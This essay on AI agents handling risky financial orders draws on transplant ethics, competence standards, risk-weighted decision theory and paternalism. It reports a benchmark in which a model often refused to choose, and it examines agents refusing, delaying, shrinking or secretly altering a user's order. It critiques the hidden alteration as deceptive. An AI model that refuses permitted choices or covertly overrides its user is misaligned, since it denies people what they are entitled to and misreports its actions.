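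Weightman, Coghlan and Clayton (2022), in *Respecting living kidney donor autonomy*, accept that doctors should refuse when donation would probably kill or gravely harm the donor, but object to refusals over much smaller risks. Their main example is Australian guidelines that call for donors to have normal kidney function and weight, no diabetes, and blood pressure that needs at most one drug. In studies from several countries, 41 to 68 percent of potential donors did not donate, usually because doctors excluded them for medical reasons.

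Their argument starts from what doctors already permit. If it is acceptable to remove a kidney from a healthy volunteer, only the additional risk from a condition such as mild obesity could justify treating another volunteer differently, and small studies suggest that this added risk is often low. They weigh it against a large benefit to the recipient. In Australia, 67 percent of people who received a kidney from a living donor were alive after 20 years, compared with 45 percent of those who received one from a deceased donor. They also count the donor's wish to help and the relief of no longer having a spouse or child on dialysis.

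Refusal can also harm people who offer to donate. About a third of the declined donors in one study said their lives were worse after they learned that they could not donate. By contrast, *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* reports that 86 to 98 percent of people who had donated would do it again. That figure is limited support for accepting riskier donors, because it comes almost entirely from people whom doctors had judged healthy enough to donate. Nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates would have regretted donating, partly because they never had the operation.

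Donors' reactions to information about risk are also hard to interpret. Several studies found that this information rarely changed their decision to donate. A mother who learns that an operation carries a 1 in 3,000 risk of death may understand the figure and still think it trivial next to her son's life, though a doctor might conclude that she wasn't really listening. The Australian guidelines advise special care with donors who seem "too willing," but Weightman and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that less healthy volunteers are worse at deciding than healthy ones.

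Mamode and colleagues find an inconsistency between organs. About 1 in 200 people who donate part of their liver die, fifteen times the risk for kidney donors, yet surgeons perform both operations. The usual defense is that a liver patient may die without a transplant, while a kidney patient can have dialysis. But the recipient's need doesn't make the operation safer for the donor. It can only justify a higher risk to the donor because the donor would suffer from losing someone they love. If that suffering counts, so should the distress of a parent whose child is doing badly on dialysis.

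They also warn against relying on relative risk. A 70-year-old man's lifetime risk of kidney failure after donating a kidney is about 0.15 percent. Diabetes that doesn't need insulin roughly triples the risk of kidney failure, which would bring his to about 0.45 percent, far below a 5 percent limit. Nobody has good data, however, on how donation affects people with diabetes. A doctor who hears only that diabetes triples his risk may refuse him, but might accept him after hearing that the risk is less than half a percent.

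These arguments weigh more against arbitrary limits than against having a limit. A center can defend its refusals better if it publishes its limit, applies it to everyone and explains each refusal than if it relies on each doctor's tolerance for risk. For disputed cases, Mamode and colleagues suggest second opinions, regional or national panels, or specialized centers for high-risk donors. Weightman and colleagues would let a doctor with a moral objection step aside and refer the donor to a colleague. Both proposals respect a surgeon's right not to operate while preventing one surgeon's refusal from ruling out the donation.

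### Whether riskier choices require more competence

A doctor who thinks a choice is terrible may start to doubt that the patient is competent to make it. Clinicians usually assess decision-making capacity by whether the patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to their own case, reason about the options and communicate a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that these assessments effectively carry the weight of a legal judgment unless someone challenges them in court.

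In the 1980s the bioethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale for judging whether a patient is competent to decide, with a stricter standard for more dangerous choices. To accept a safe and effective treatment, a patient needs only to be aware of the situation and agree. If the treatment is riskier or its benefits are less certain, the patient has to understand the options and choose between them. To refuse a treatment that would clearly save their life, they must also appreciate what the refusal means and be able to give reasons for it based on their own values.

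The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the best-known version in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They saw a test of competence as a way to balance two mistakes: letting people harm themselves when they can't really decide, and taking decisions away from people who can. The first mistake matters more when the likely harm is greater, so in those cases they would demand more of the patient. One strange consequence is that a mildly confused man with a dangerous infection might be competent to accept antibiotics but not to refuse them.

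Mark Wicclair, another philosopher, objected that this makes competence depend on the outcome when it should depend on the patient's abilities. The man hears the same facts about the same drug whether he says yes or no. If he understands them well enough to give one answer, it is hard to see why he doesn't understand them well enough to give the other. The scale also lets doctors overrule patients by raising the standard whenever they dislike the answer. And a riskier decision isn't necessarily harder to understand. A patient may easily understand that refusing an amputation will be fatal, but find a fairly safe experimental treatment very hard to understand.

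The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert wanted doctors to be more open about why they overrule patients. If a doctor overrules a patient because the patient's choice would be disastrous and the patient has no adequate reason for it, they thought the doctor should say so and defend the decision, rather than hide the real reason by calling the patient incompetent.

Buchanan and Brock can answer that accepting and refusing are different decisions, because the patient has to grasp what will follow from each. Other philosophers keep the definition of competence fixed and ask only for better *evidence* of it when more is at stake. Let q be the probability that a patient is competent, V the wrong done by overruling a competent patient, and H the harm done by letting an incompetent one go ahead. A doctor who wants to minimize the expected damage should respect the choice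 when qV is greater than (1 − q)H, which means when

q > H / (H + V).

If H and V are equal, the doctor needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the patient is competent. If H is nine times V, the doctor needs to be more than 90 percent sure. The patient's abilities and the standard they must meet are the same in both cases.

This reply avoids most of Wicclair's objection, but it assumes that V stays the same as the stakes rise, when V often rises too. Forcing an amputation on a competent woman wrongs her far more than making her take an aspirin. If H and V both grow tenfold, the required certainty does not change. High stakes are a good reason to examine a patient more carefully, but they don't always justify being more willing to overrule the patient.

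English law contains elements of both views. In Re T (1992), the Court of Appeal said that the more serious a decision is, the greater the capacity a patient needs to make it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people must be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way to have capacity, but an unwise decision does not by itself show that they lack it.

For Ana, the version based on evidence is the most useful. Her agent has good reason to check her understanding more thoroughly before a $10,000 order than before a $50 one. But if she can explain what she would live on after a failed trade, the agent can't treat the trade's danger as proof that she is confused.

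### What carries over to agents

Medical law and ethics treat a refusal very differently from a request. A competent adult may refuse almost any treatment, including a blood transfusion that would save their life, but can't make a surgeon operate. Carla resembles the patient who refuses, so investing her savings against her instructions would be like treating a patient who has refused. Ana resembles the willing donor, because she wants someone else to carry out a risky act for her. If Ana tells the agent to cancel the order before it goes through, her claim is as strong as Carla's.

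An agent may not be justified in declining whenever a surgeon would be. Surgeons can appeal to their conscience and to the injury they would cause with their own hands. Software probably can't, though the company behind it may have its own reasons not to offer a service. Refusal also affects the two people differently, because a donor whom every center rejects can't donate, while Ana can place the order through another app in a minute. The agent's refusal therefore restricts her less than those rejections restrict the donor, but it also protects her less.

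Medical consent is much more specific than the permission people usually give an agent. Lentine and colleagues describe a process in which the center tells the donor about their individual risks, confirms that they understand them and gives them time to think. Consent to the removal of one kidney doesn't cover other procedures. By that standard, ticking a box at sign-up to say she accepts high risk would not count as Ana's consent to fifty later trades. An agent could come closer to the medical standard by telling her how much she might lose over the whole series and asking whether she accepts that loss.

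Extra time can also do harm. Kousios and colleagues note that long evaluations frustrate donors and may keep recipients on dialysis longer. Ana might likewise miss a good price by waiting a day, though most purchases and trades that would use up someone's savings can wait that long.

Transplant centers also try to find out whether anyone is pressuring the donor. Staff should obtain consent while the recipient and family are out of the room, and at least one key member of the team should have no part in the recipient's care. An agent can't see who is sitting next to Ana or who persuaded her to buy, but it can ask how she heard about the trade, which might uncover a scam that no estimate of her savings would reveal. The company that runs the agent may also have a conflict of interest if it earns a fee on every order. In that case, whoever sets the limit on her losses should not also be responsible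 for increasing the number of trades.

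## What a delegate owes to the person's attitude to risk

A delegate, meaning anyone who chooses for someone else, can agree with that person about everything except risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) describes a patient with a life-threatening illness and two possible treatments. The first would certainly shorten the patient's life by two years. The second has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise wouldn't shorten it at all, so the average loss is 1.8 years, slightly less than with the first. A patient who values every year equally may still reasonably prefer the first, to rule out losing eighteen. A relative deciding for this patient could know all the patient's values and all the odds and still not know which treatment to choose.

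### Separating the size of a loss from its weight

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, for how much the person values it, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adds a third ingredient, the risk function r(p), which is the weight a person gives to a benefit that they have a chance p of getting. (It is not the coefficient of risk aversion, r, from the earlier formulas.) For a bet with two outcomes,

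value of the bet = worst + r(p) × (best − worst).

The person is sure to get at least the worst outcome and has a chance p of getting the improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives the improvement less weight than its probability, as with r(p) = p², and a bold person gives it more, as with r(p) = √p.

When there are more than two outcomes, each further improvement gets the weight r(p) for the chance of doing at least that well. In Buchak's example, someone with a dull, secure job worth 4 can join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of leading to a life worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its value is

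1 + r(0.8) × 3 + r(0.3) × 2 + r(0.01) × 1.

That comes to 4.01 for a neutral person, 3.10 for the cautious one and 4.88 for the bold one. All three agree about the jobs and the odds, but the cautious person stays and the other two leave.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each make a bet with a 60 percent chance of winning $10,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing $10,000. For both, losing has a utility of 0 and winning has a utility of 100. For Ana, not betting has a utility of 80, because losing would mean missing the rent, while winning would only make her life more comfortable. For Ben, not betting has a utility of 50, because gaining or losing $10,000 matters about equally to him. The bet has a utility of 100 × r(0.6).

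| r(p) | Value of the bet | Ana (keeping is worth 80) | Ben (keeping is worth 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 36 | declines | declines |
| p | 60 | declines | accepts |
| √p | 77.5 | declines | accepts |
| p^0.4 | 81.5 | accepts | accepts |

In the two middle rows, Ana and Ben have the same attitude to risk but choose differently because Ana has less capacity for loss. Carla's finances are the same as Ben's, so keeping her money might also be worth 50 to her, but she declines if her risk function is p². In the formula, the utilities reflect capacity for loss, and r(p) reflects risk tolerance.

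The last row shows that someone with very high risk tolerance can rationally accept a bet she can't afford to lose. Ana accepts once the exponent falls below about 0.44. If losing were so terrible that keeping her money was worth 99, she would accept only with an exponent below 0.02, but for any finite loss, some exponent is low enough for her to accept. An adviser who treats capacity for loss as a ceiling is therefore adding a judgment about what a delegate should do, which doesn't follow from the theory of what Ana may rationally choose.

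The 80 is also supposed to be Ana's own valuation, but an agent can estimate it without asking her about gambles. Health economists do something similar when they ask people to rate states of health, or ask how many years of life they would give up to be well.

### Whether one curve is enough

Orthodox expected utility theorists reply that the risk function is unnecessary, because the utilities can already represent a person's attitude to risk. Thoma's seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents* gives an example in which the utility of an amount of money is its square root. A certain £100 then has a utility of 10, while a 50 percent chance of £300 has an expected utility of 8.66, although it pays £150 on average. The person chooses the £100 because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Merton's formula also represents risk aversion through the utilities, with a single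 coefficient for both taste and circumstances.

The same method can describe the boldest Ana. With r(p) = p^0.4, she is indifferent between betting and keeping her money at a 57 percent chance of winning, where r(p) = 0.8. An orthodox theorist would say that keeping the money is worth 57 to her, not 80, and that she accepts because 60 is more than 57. This predicts the same choice without r. If the agent only has to predict whether Ana would take this bet, the simpler theory works just as well.

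The delegate does lose information if it also needs to know what the bet could do to her. Someone with Ben's finances and a slightly cautious risk function, p^1.24, is also indifferent at 57 percent. The orthodox theorist gives both people the same number, although one of them would miss the rent after a loss and the other would hardly notice.

Orthodox theorists disagree about what the 57 means. Some take utility to measure how much a person values an outcome, which makes 57 the wrong number, since the rent matters as much to a bold Ana as to a timid one. Others take utility to be whatever number fits the person's choices. On that view 57 may be correct, but the agent can't use it as evidence of how much harm a loss would do.

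A single curve also fails to fit some common choices. In a famous puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, people can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. Offered an 11 percent chance of $1 million or a 10 percent chance of $5 million, most choose the second. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

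0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and the second implies the opposite. With r(p) = p², both choices make sense as long as $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million.

Orthodox theorists can answer that people who choose this way are making a mistake, which a delegate shouldn't copy. Buchak's theory gives up some consistency rules that these theorists find compelling, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites critics who doubt that the theory handles the Allais choices as well as it seems to. An agent can act before philosophers settle this, because even if it uses one curve to predict Ana's choices, it can keep a separate estimate of what a loss would do to her.

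### Three views of choosing for someone else

Thoma distinguishes three answers to the relative's problem. On the *permissive* view, a delegate may act on any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends some freedom of this kind because delegates feel responsible for their choices. A daughter who chooses her father's treatment has to live with the result, so she may reasonably choose more cautiously than he would. Professionals get similar leeway. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a doctor doesn't have to order every test a nervous patient wants.

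But if the choice of attitude belongs to the delegate, Thoma sees no clear reason why the delegate may be more cautious than the person but not bolder. Few people would defend an adviser who put Carla's savings into stocks because the adviser enjoys risk. Bovens's argument also seems not to apply to software, which doesn't have to live with the result. If agents could use their own attitudes to risk, how they treated a user would depend on the model behind the app. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, most of the newest models tended to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

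On the *required* view, every delegate must use one particular attitude to risk, whatever the person prefers. Some health economists in effect treat every patient as neutral toward risk, because they measure the value of health states without involving risk and then maximize the average. A single standard is easy to check and treats everyone alike. It can also prevent odd results when a decision affects several people. Suppose two people have the bold risk function √p. Plan A gives each of them 60 for certain. Under Plan B, a coin toss decides which of them gets 100 and which gets nothing. Each values Plan B at about 71 and so prefers it, even though Plan A is certain to produce a larger total and share it equally. The philosophers Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Fiat use a more general result to argue that delegates should at least sometimes use a single neutral or cautious attitude.

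That argument is much weaker when a person risks only their own money. Ben and Carla aren't competing for a share of anything. A neutral standard would make Carla's agent take a bet she doesn't want, and a very cautious standard would stop Ben from taking a bet he wants and can easily afford.

On the *deferential* view, a delegate should act on the person's own attitude to risk, or on a best guess at it after a reasonable effort to find out. One argument for this is that attitudes to risk help determine which gambles are in a person's interest, so the treatment with a sure loss of two years may be better for a cautious patient. Another is that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting how they would choose under risk. The objection is that people may not want their delegates to imitate them. Someone who knows she is timid may hire an adviser because she wants a bolder person to invest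 for her.

People who choose for others don't follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. Whether people took more or less risk for others than for themselves varied with the setting.

Deference is also difficult in practice. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices matched 74 percent of their later ones, and an agent that saw only the written instructions matched 71 percent. An agent that saw just two earlier choices did as well as the one that saw the instructions. Participants' pay could depend on how clearly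 they explained themselves, but both agents still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. When people chose which of the two agents should act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

### Caution when the attitude is unknown

An agent often has to act before it knows much about a user's attitude to risk. Buchak illustrates this with an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder. The injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if it is a spasm and mild pain if it is a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either treatment for himself. Buchak thinks that you should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or you know that he would take the risk.

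Buchak concludes from cases like this that a delegate should defer to the person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Tastes don't call for a similar default. If you are buying ice cream for a stranger, you might choose chocolate because most people prefer it. But learning that most people would risk the heat wouldn't entitle you to apply it to someone who might not.

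Buchak defends the default by asking what the delegate could say to the person afterward. Someone in intense pain can ask why you didn't use ice, and "it might have been a spasm" is a poor answer. A person who missed out on relief also deserves an explanation, though a weaker one will do, so the default isn't extreme. Someone who always stays home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but Buchak would call that attitude unreasonable.

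Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the default counts losses more heavily than missed gains without good reason. If a financial adviser is much more cautious than the client, the client may end up far poorer than necessary, and has as much reason to complain as someone who lost money. Assuming that losses matter more is already a cautious attitude, so it can't justify one. According to Thoma, the philosopher Hecht also argues that a delegate may take a risk for someone if it could lift that person to a minimally decent life. That argument might apply to Ana if she needed $24,000 to keep her home, but even winning this bet would leave her $2,000 short.

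The default also gives little guidance until someone decides how much caution is reasonable. Suppose an agent knows Ben's finances but nothing about his attitude to risk. If p² is the most cautious reasonable risk function, the bet is worth 36, less than the 50 from declining, so the agent should decline it for him. If the limit is p^1.3, the bet is worth 51.5 and the agent should accept. The default doesn't always favor cash either, because inflation makes cash risky.

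Buchak also leaves open what counts as knowing someone's attitude to risk. It might mean knowing their attitude in general, in the relevant part of life, or to this particular choice. People's answers vary so much that one questionnaire reply is a weak basis for abandoning the default when most of someone's savings are at stake.

A company that sets one default for a million users has the further problem of choosing for a group. Buchak applies the cautious default to whole societies, and others have extended it to future generations. Mogensen objects to the extension to future generations, partly because it is hard to combine the interests of many people. Buchak (2026) has since outlined a single framework for choosing for others, whether or not the delegate knows their attitude to risk. It closely ties these choices to the fair distribution of benefits and burdens.

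### Whether risk matters for its own sake

How much a delegate must defer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Buchak treats it as a strategy for getting what one wants. Other philosophers, including Orri Stefánsson, Richard Bradley and Paul Weirich, think that people can also care about risk for its own sake.

Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with an adviser who secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the client ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the client's caution was only a way of protecting the money, the client has lost nothing of value. If the client also disliked having the savings at risk, the adviser did something bad for the client even though it worked. (The client may have been wronged in either case, because the adviser kept it secret.)

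If people value safety or risk for its own sake, the usual reasons to respect their values also apply to their attitudes to risk. The case for deference is weaker if those attitudes are merely strategies for achieving other goals. Thoma compares such strategies to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand of two identical heads of lettuce. A friend who takes the right-hand one does not disrespect the shopper. But even as a strategy, a person's caution may be part of their character or reflect a firm resolution, and respecting their autonomy may include respecting how they pursue their goals as well as which goals they have.

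Carla's agent could treat her very differently depending on why she avoids risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from Charles Schwab, a brokerage, that compares hypothetical portfolios between 1970 and 2014. With 30 percent in stocks, $10,000 grew to about $390,000, and the maximum loss was 14 percent. With 80 percent in stocks, it grew to about $892,000, but the maximum loss was 44 percent. If Carla avoids risk only because she wants to be secure in old age, she may conclude from these figures that she has chosen a poor strategy. If she hates the thought of watching her savings fall by 44 percent, the higher final balance may not make up for that distress.

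Ana's boldness could also be of either kind. If she enjoys the thrill, a $100 bet might give her most of what she wants. If she is trying to pay off a debt, the agent can look for a better way to do that, such as asking the lender for more time. Learning which it is could resolve the conflict without anyone overriding her. Many people probably have some of both, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart from choices alone, so the agent could ask, "If a safer plan got you the same amount of money, would you miss anything about this one?"

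### Whether the agent stands in for its user or its designer

So far the delegate has been acting for one person, but a company that designs an agent makes the same choice for everyone who uses it. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* asks whether an artificial agent should stand in for its user or for people who control many agents, such as designers and regulators.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue center can send its only team to either of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once might reasonably prefer to save one person for certain. But suppose a designer has to set a rule for 100 independent cases of this kind. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the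 second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. It looks unreasonable for the designer to insist on the certain option.

A self-driving car raises the same problem. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing a person who is stumbling beside the road. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, always staying would kill about 300 people, while always changing lanes would kill about 200.

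Thoma finds good arguments both for letting users decide how much risk their agents take and for letting designers decide. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so letting users decide avoids imposing one view on all of them. Users may also feel responsible for what their agents do, which is a burden if they would never have made the same choice. But if designers follow every user's caution in cases like these, more people will almost certainly die. Letting designers decide avoids those extra deaths, but it gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make themselves.

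The argument for designers works less well for money. In Thoma's cases, every life counts equally, so the designer can add them up, but an extra dollar matters more to Ana than to Ben. If a designer placed the 60 percent bet for 100,000 people like Ana, they would gain $2,000 each on average, but about 40,000 of them would be unable to pay next month's rent in full. A designer who added up utilities instead would decline for all of them, since their average utility would be 60 with the bet and 80 without it. The same designer would accept for everyone with Ben's finances, including Carla. Thinking like a designer can therefore protect Ana, but it means overruling Carla. The argument also depends on the bets being independent, and if 100,000 agents buy the same stock, they will all win or lose together.

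A single user can be in a similar position to the designer if an agent makes many small decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred, which would earn $12,500 on average and have only about a 7 percent chance of an overall loss. An agent could reasonably take more risk on each of many small, independent choices than its user would on a single one, provided the user can afford a losing streak.

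### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design agents. A *proxy* represents its user, as a lawyer or personal assistant does, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a product for getting good results. Its developer sets its attitude to risk, and users choose from a menu, as employees choose a retirement fund.

The proxy model makes most sense when an agent acts in the user's name. If the agent sends emails and makes commitments much bolder than anything the user would have agreed to, it misrepresents the user, who may fairly deny responsibility for them. The main objection is that a faithful proxy would copy even a reckless attitude. The proxy would also need to know the user well, but even the better agent in Ellis and Huang's experiment had trouble predicting simple lottery choices.

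Tools avoid most of that guesswork. A developer can test each one and publish its record, which for an AI travel agent might include how many flights its users miss and how long they wait at airports. People can then choose by results instead of describing their own attitudes. But a small set of tools won't suit everyone. The least risky of the three portfolios in Schwab's table has 30 percent in stocks, which is too much for Carla. Ana might pick the riskiest option available, and she couldn't learn from a record averaged over many users how a loss would affect someone with as little in savings as she has.

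The two models can also be combined. Clatterbuck and colleagues list several arrangements between full deference and a fixed attitude, such as a default that adjusts partway to the user, or deference within limits that the developer sets. They argue that developers have a reason to set limits because they share responsibility for what their agents do and owe users a duty of care. For example, a company that lets an agent put someone's entire savings into lottery tickets shares the blame with the customer who asked for it.

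With such limits, an agent could follow Carla's caution and Ben's boldness without difficulty. It is much less clear what the agent should do if Ana's risk function really is p^0.4. She would then value the rent as much as anyone, understand the odds and still prefer to bet. Buchak doesn't say whether a delegate should defer to an attitude that is consistent but unreasonable, or exactly where unreasonable attitudes begin.

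## When overriding a willing person is justified

Suppose Ana has seen the odds, thought about them overnight and explained what she would live on if the trade failed, and she still wants to make it. If the agent refused her order for her own good, that would be paternalistic. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may treat a competent adult that way, and the answer depends partly on what the agent does to her order and why.

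### From Mill to Conly

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others could warn, argue or plead with the person, but not compel them. One of his reasons was that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than outsiders do, who must rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case.

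Mill argued that if a stranger is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a passerby may pull him back, because the stranger doesn't want to fall into the river. But when harm is possible but not certain, only the stranger can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so the passerby may only warn him. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited to reflect. If Ana's trade has a 40 percent chance of total loss, Mill would have the agent warn her and then respect her answer.

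Joel Feinberg built a theory out of such exceptions in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft* paternalism protects people from choices that are not really voluntary, such as those made while misinformed, drunk or under threat. It also permits a short interruption to find out whether a choice is voluntary. *Hard* paternalism protects people even from fully voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted the soft kind, which he thought was hardly paternalism at all, and rejected the hard kind. Like defenders of the sliding scale of competence in medicine, he wanted better proof that a choice was voluntary when it was more dangerous.

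In an earlier article, Feinberg imagined a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient answers that the drug is harmless, the two disagree about a fact, and the doctor's knowledge should prevail. If he says he wants to be harmed, somebody should check his state of mind. If he says the pleasure is worth the harm, he has made a choice about his own life, and Feinberg didn't think the state should stop him. Ana could give any of these answers. Her agent can correct her if she thinks the trade is safe, and should check her state of mind if she seems to want to lose. But if she knows the odds and thinks the chance of winning is worth it, soft paternalism gives the agent no reason to stop her.

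Making sure a user knows the risks takes more than putting a warning on the screen. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice* that the British Gambling Commission asked players what "informed choice" meant to them and found that people can have information available without feeling informed.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), accepted some hard paternalism because rational people would agree to it in advance. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to be released. Dworkin thought people would accept similar limits as insurance against their own worst decisions, such as those that are dangerous and irreversible or made under great pressure. He put a heavy burden of proof on whoever imposes the limit, and thought they should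 use any alternative that leaves people free, even if it is expensive.

Ana's agent can ask her at sign-up whether she agrees that it should never touch the rent money, so it doesn't have to rely later on even a plausible guess about what she would have agreed to. If she accepts the limit, enforcing it later is much easier to justify, although she may since have changed her mind for good reasons. If she refuses it, the agent can hardly claim that she would have agreed.

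In *Nudge* (2008) and earlier articles, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "libertarian paternalism," which avoids coercion. It steers people toward what they themselves would judge to be better but leaves every option open and easy to choose. An agent could fill in Ana's order at $4,500, which would leave her three months of spending, and let her change the figure. This might help someone who had typed $10,000 without much thought, but Ana will type it again.

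In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that coercion is sometimes the best way to help people get what they themselves want, because they predictably misjudge risks and neglect the future. Conly would ban cigarettes for this reason. Conly considers such a limit justified only if it serves people's own long-term aims, it works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no other measure would do the job more efficiently.

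Ana's case may not meet these conditions. One agent's refusal may not stop her, since she can go elsewhere, but a law that bound every broker might. If her risk function is p^0.4, the trade is a good bet by her own standards. Conly's argument fits better if Ana cares far more about the rent than about the trade and is making a mistake she would later recognize.

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong think paternalism is wrong mainly because it is insulting. Shiffrin (2000) defines it as substituting your own judgment for someone else's, on matters within that person's control, because you think yours is better. Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), objects to acting on a negative judgment about an adult's ability to run her own life even when she has the relevant information. Neither account requires force, so an agent could insult Ana by refusing to help her, even if she remains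 free to trade elsewhere and the refusal saves her money. However, Quong allows that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify the insult.

Conly replies that it isn't insulting to act on weaknesses that everyone shares, including the people who make the rules. This defends a limit on every user better than it defends a limit only on users the agent has classed as unsophisticated. An agent's judgment belongs to its developers, who have never met Ana. Some people would find a general rule less insulting than a personal refusal, while others would mind that nobody had considered their case.

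### Five things an agent can do with the order

| What the agent does | What Ana can still do | Whether it is paternalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her | Go ahead at once | No, if the warning is accurate and easy to dismiss |
| Delays the order by a day | Go ahead tomorrow, perhaps at a worse price | Softly, if the delay is for checking that she means it |
| Buys $1,000 worth instead and tells her | Place the rest elsewhere | Yes, if it is for her own good |
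| Declines and tells her | Place the order elsewhere | Depends on the reason |
| Changes the order and hides the change | Nothing, until she finds out | Yes, if it is for her own good, and it is also deceptive |

An agent that gives Ana one accurate warning treats her as someone who can use information, but it stops doing so if it repeats the warning a fifth time or exaggerates the danger. Similarly, delaying her order for one night gives her time to think, but if she confirms it in the morning, delaying it another night is only a way to wear her down.

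Shrinking the user's order without asking can leave her worse off than refusing it would. If she needs to double her money to pay a $24,000 debt, a $1,000 bet can't win her enough, but she could still lose the $1,000. She also never asked for that bet. The agent can avoid both problems by proposing the smaller order and waiting for her answer.

The last option is by far the hardest to defend. Ana would think she had $10,000 in the asset and might turn down work or promise someone money because of it. She couldn't object or take her business elsewhere, because she wouldn't know anything had happened. Thaler and Sunstein would also reject this option, because they borrow a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that forbids officials from adopting policies they could not defend in public to the people affected.

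### Reasons other than Ana's own good

Mill thought that people who waste their money and can then no longer support their families or pay their debts may deserve punishment for that failure, but not for the extravagance itself. Ana can accept a risk for herself, but not for people who depend on her or have lent her money. If she has a daughter at home, a failed trade could leave the child without secure housing. If she owes her brother $3,000, she is partly betting with money she needs to repay him.

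These reasons justify only limited intervention. Protecting the brother's $3,000 would still let Ana bet $9,000. Protecting the daughter might require setting aside several months' rent, but not limiting how Ana uses the rest of her money. Nobody appointed the agent to act for either of them. Parents often spend money in ways that leave less for their children, and few people would want an agent that supervised all such spending.

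A delegate may also refuse to avoid taking part in the harm. Courts sometimes decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts, and Shiffrin argues that they can do so to avoid assisting exploitation, rather than to protect the weaker party from her own choices. A company might likewise be unwilling to build something that empties people's savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that reckless agents can expose their developers to legal and reputational damage as well as moral blame. They also worry about "responsibility gaps," in which nobody is accountable for what an agent did.

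This reason is hard to separate from paternalism. The company would place the same trade for Ben, and it objects to placing Ana's only because of what the loss would do to her. It can at least limit its refusal to its own part, by declining openly and leaving her free to trade elsewhere, without freezing her account or pestering her to change her mind. The reason is also less convincing from a company that takes a fee on every other risky order. Mill was sure that the law must tolerate gambling, but he hesitated over whether people should be free to make a living from it by keeping gambling houses.

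### What people do with power over others' choices

Anyone who overrides Ana for her own good needs to know what is good for her. Experiments suggest that people tend to judge this by what they would choose for themselves.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) gave 303 people in Cologne control over another participant's options. One menu offered €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. The controllers could remove options, or leave them in and advise against them. They gained nothing either way. The other participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare them any temptation.

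The controllers removed the least patient option in 33 percent of decisions and the most patient one in 5 percent. Thirty-eight percent of them never removed anything in the main part of the experiment. When they removed something, they thought the smaller menu was better for the other person in 65 percent of cases. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

The controllers' behavior didn't fit the usual economic justification for such limits, that immediate rewards tempt people into choices they regret. They imposed at least as many limits when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, so that no reward was immediate. Ambuehl and colleagues found that more patient controllers imposed more patience on others. Controllers also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did, so even the strict ones misjudged how often their limits would matter. They did take the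 other person's wishes into account, and were stricter with someone who regretted being impatient than with someone who was happy that way.

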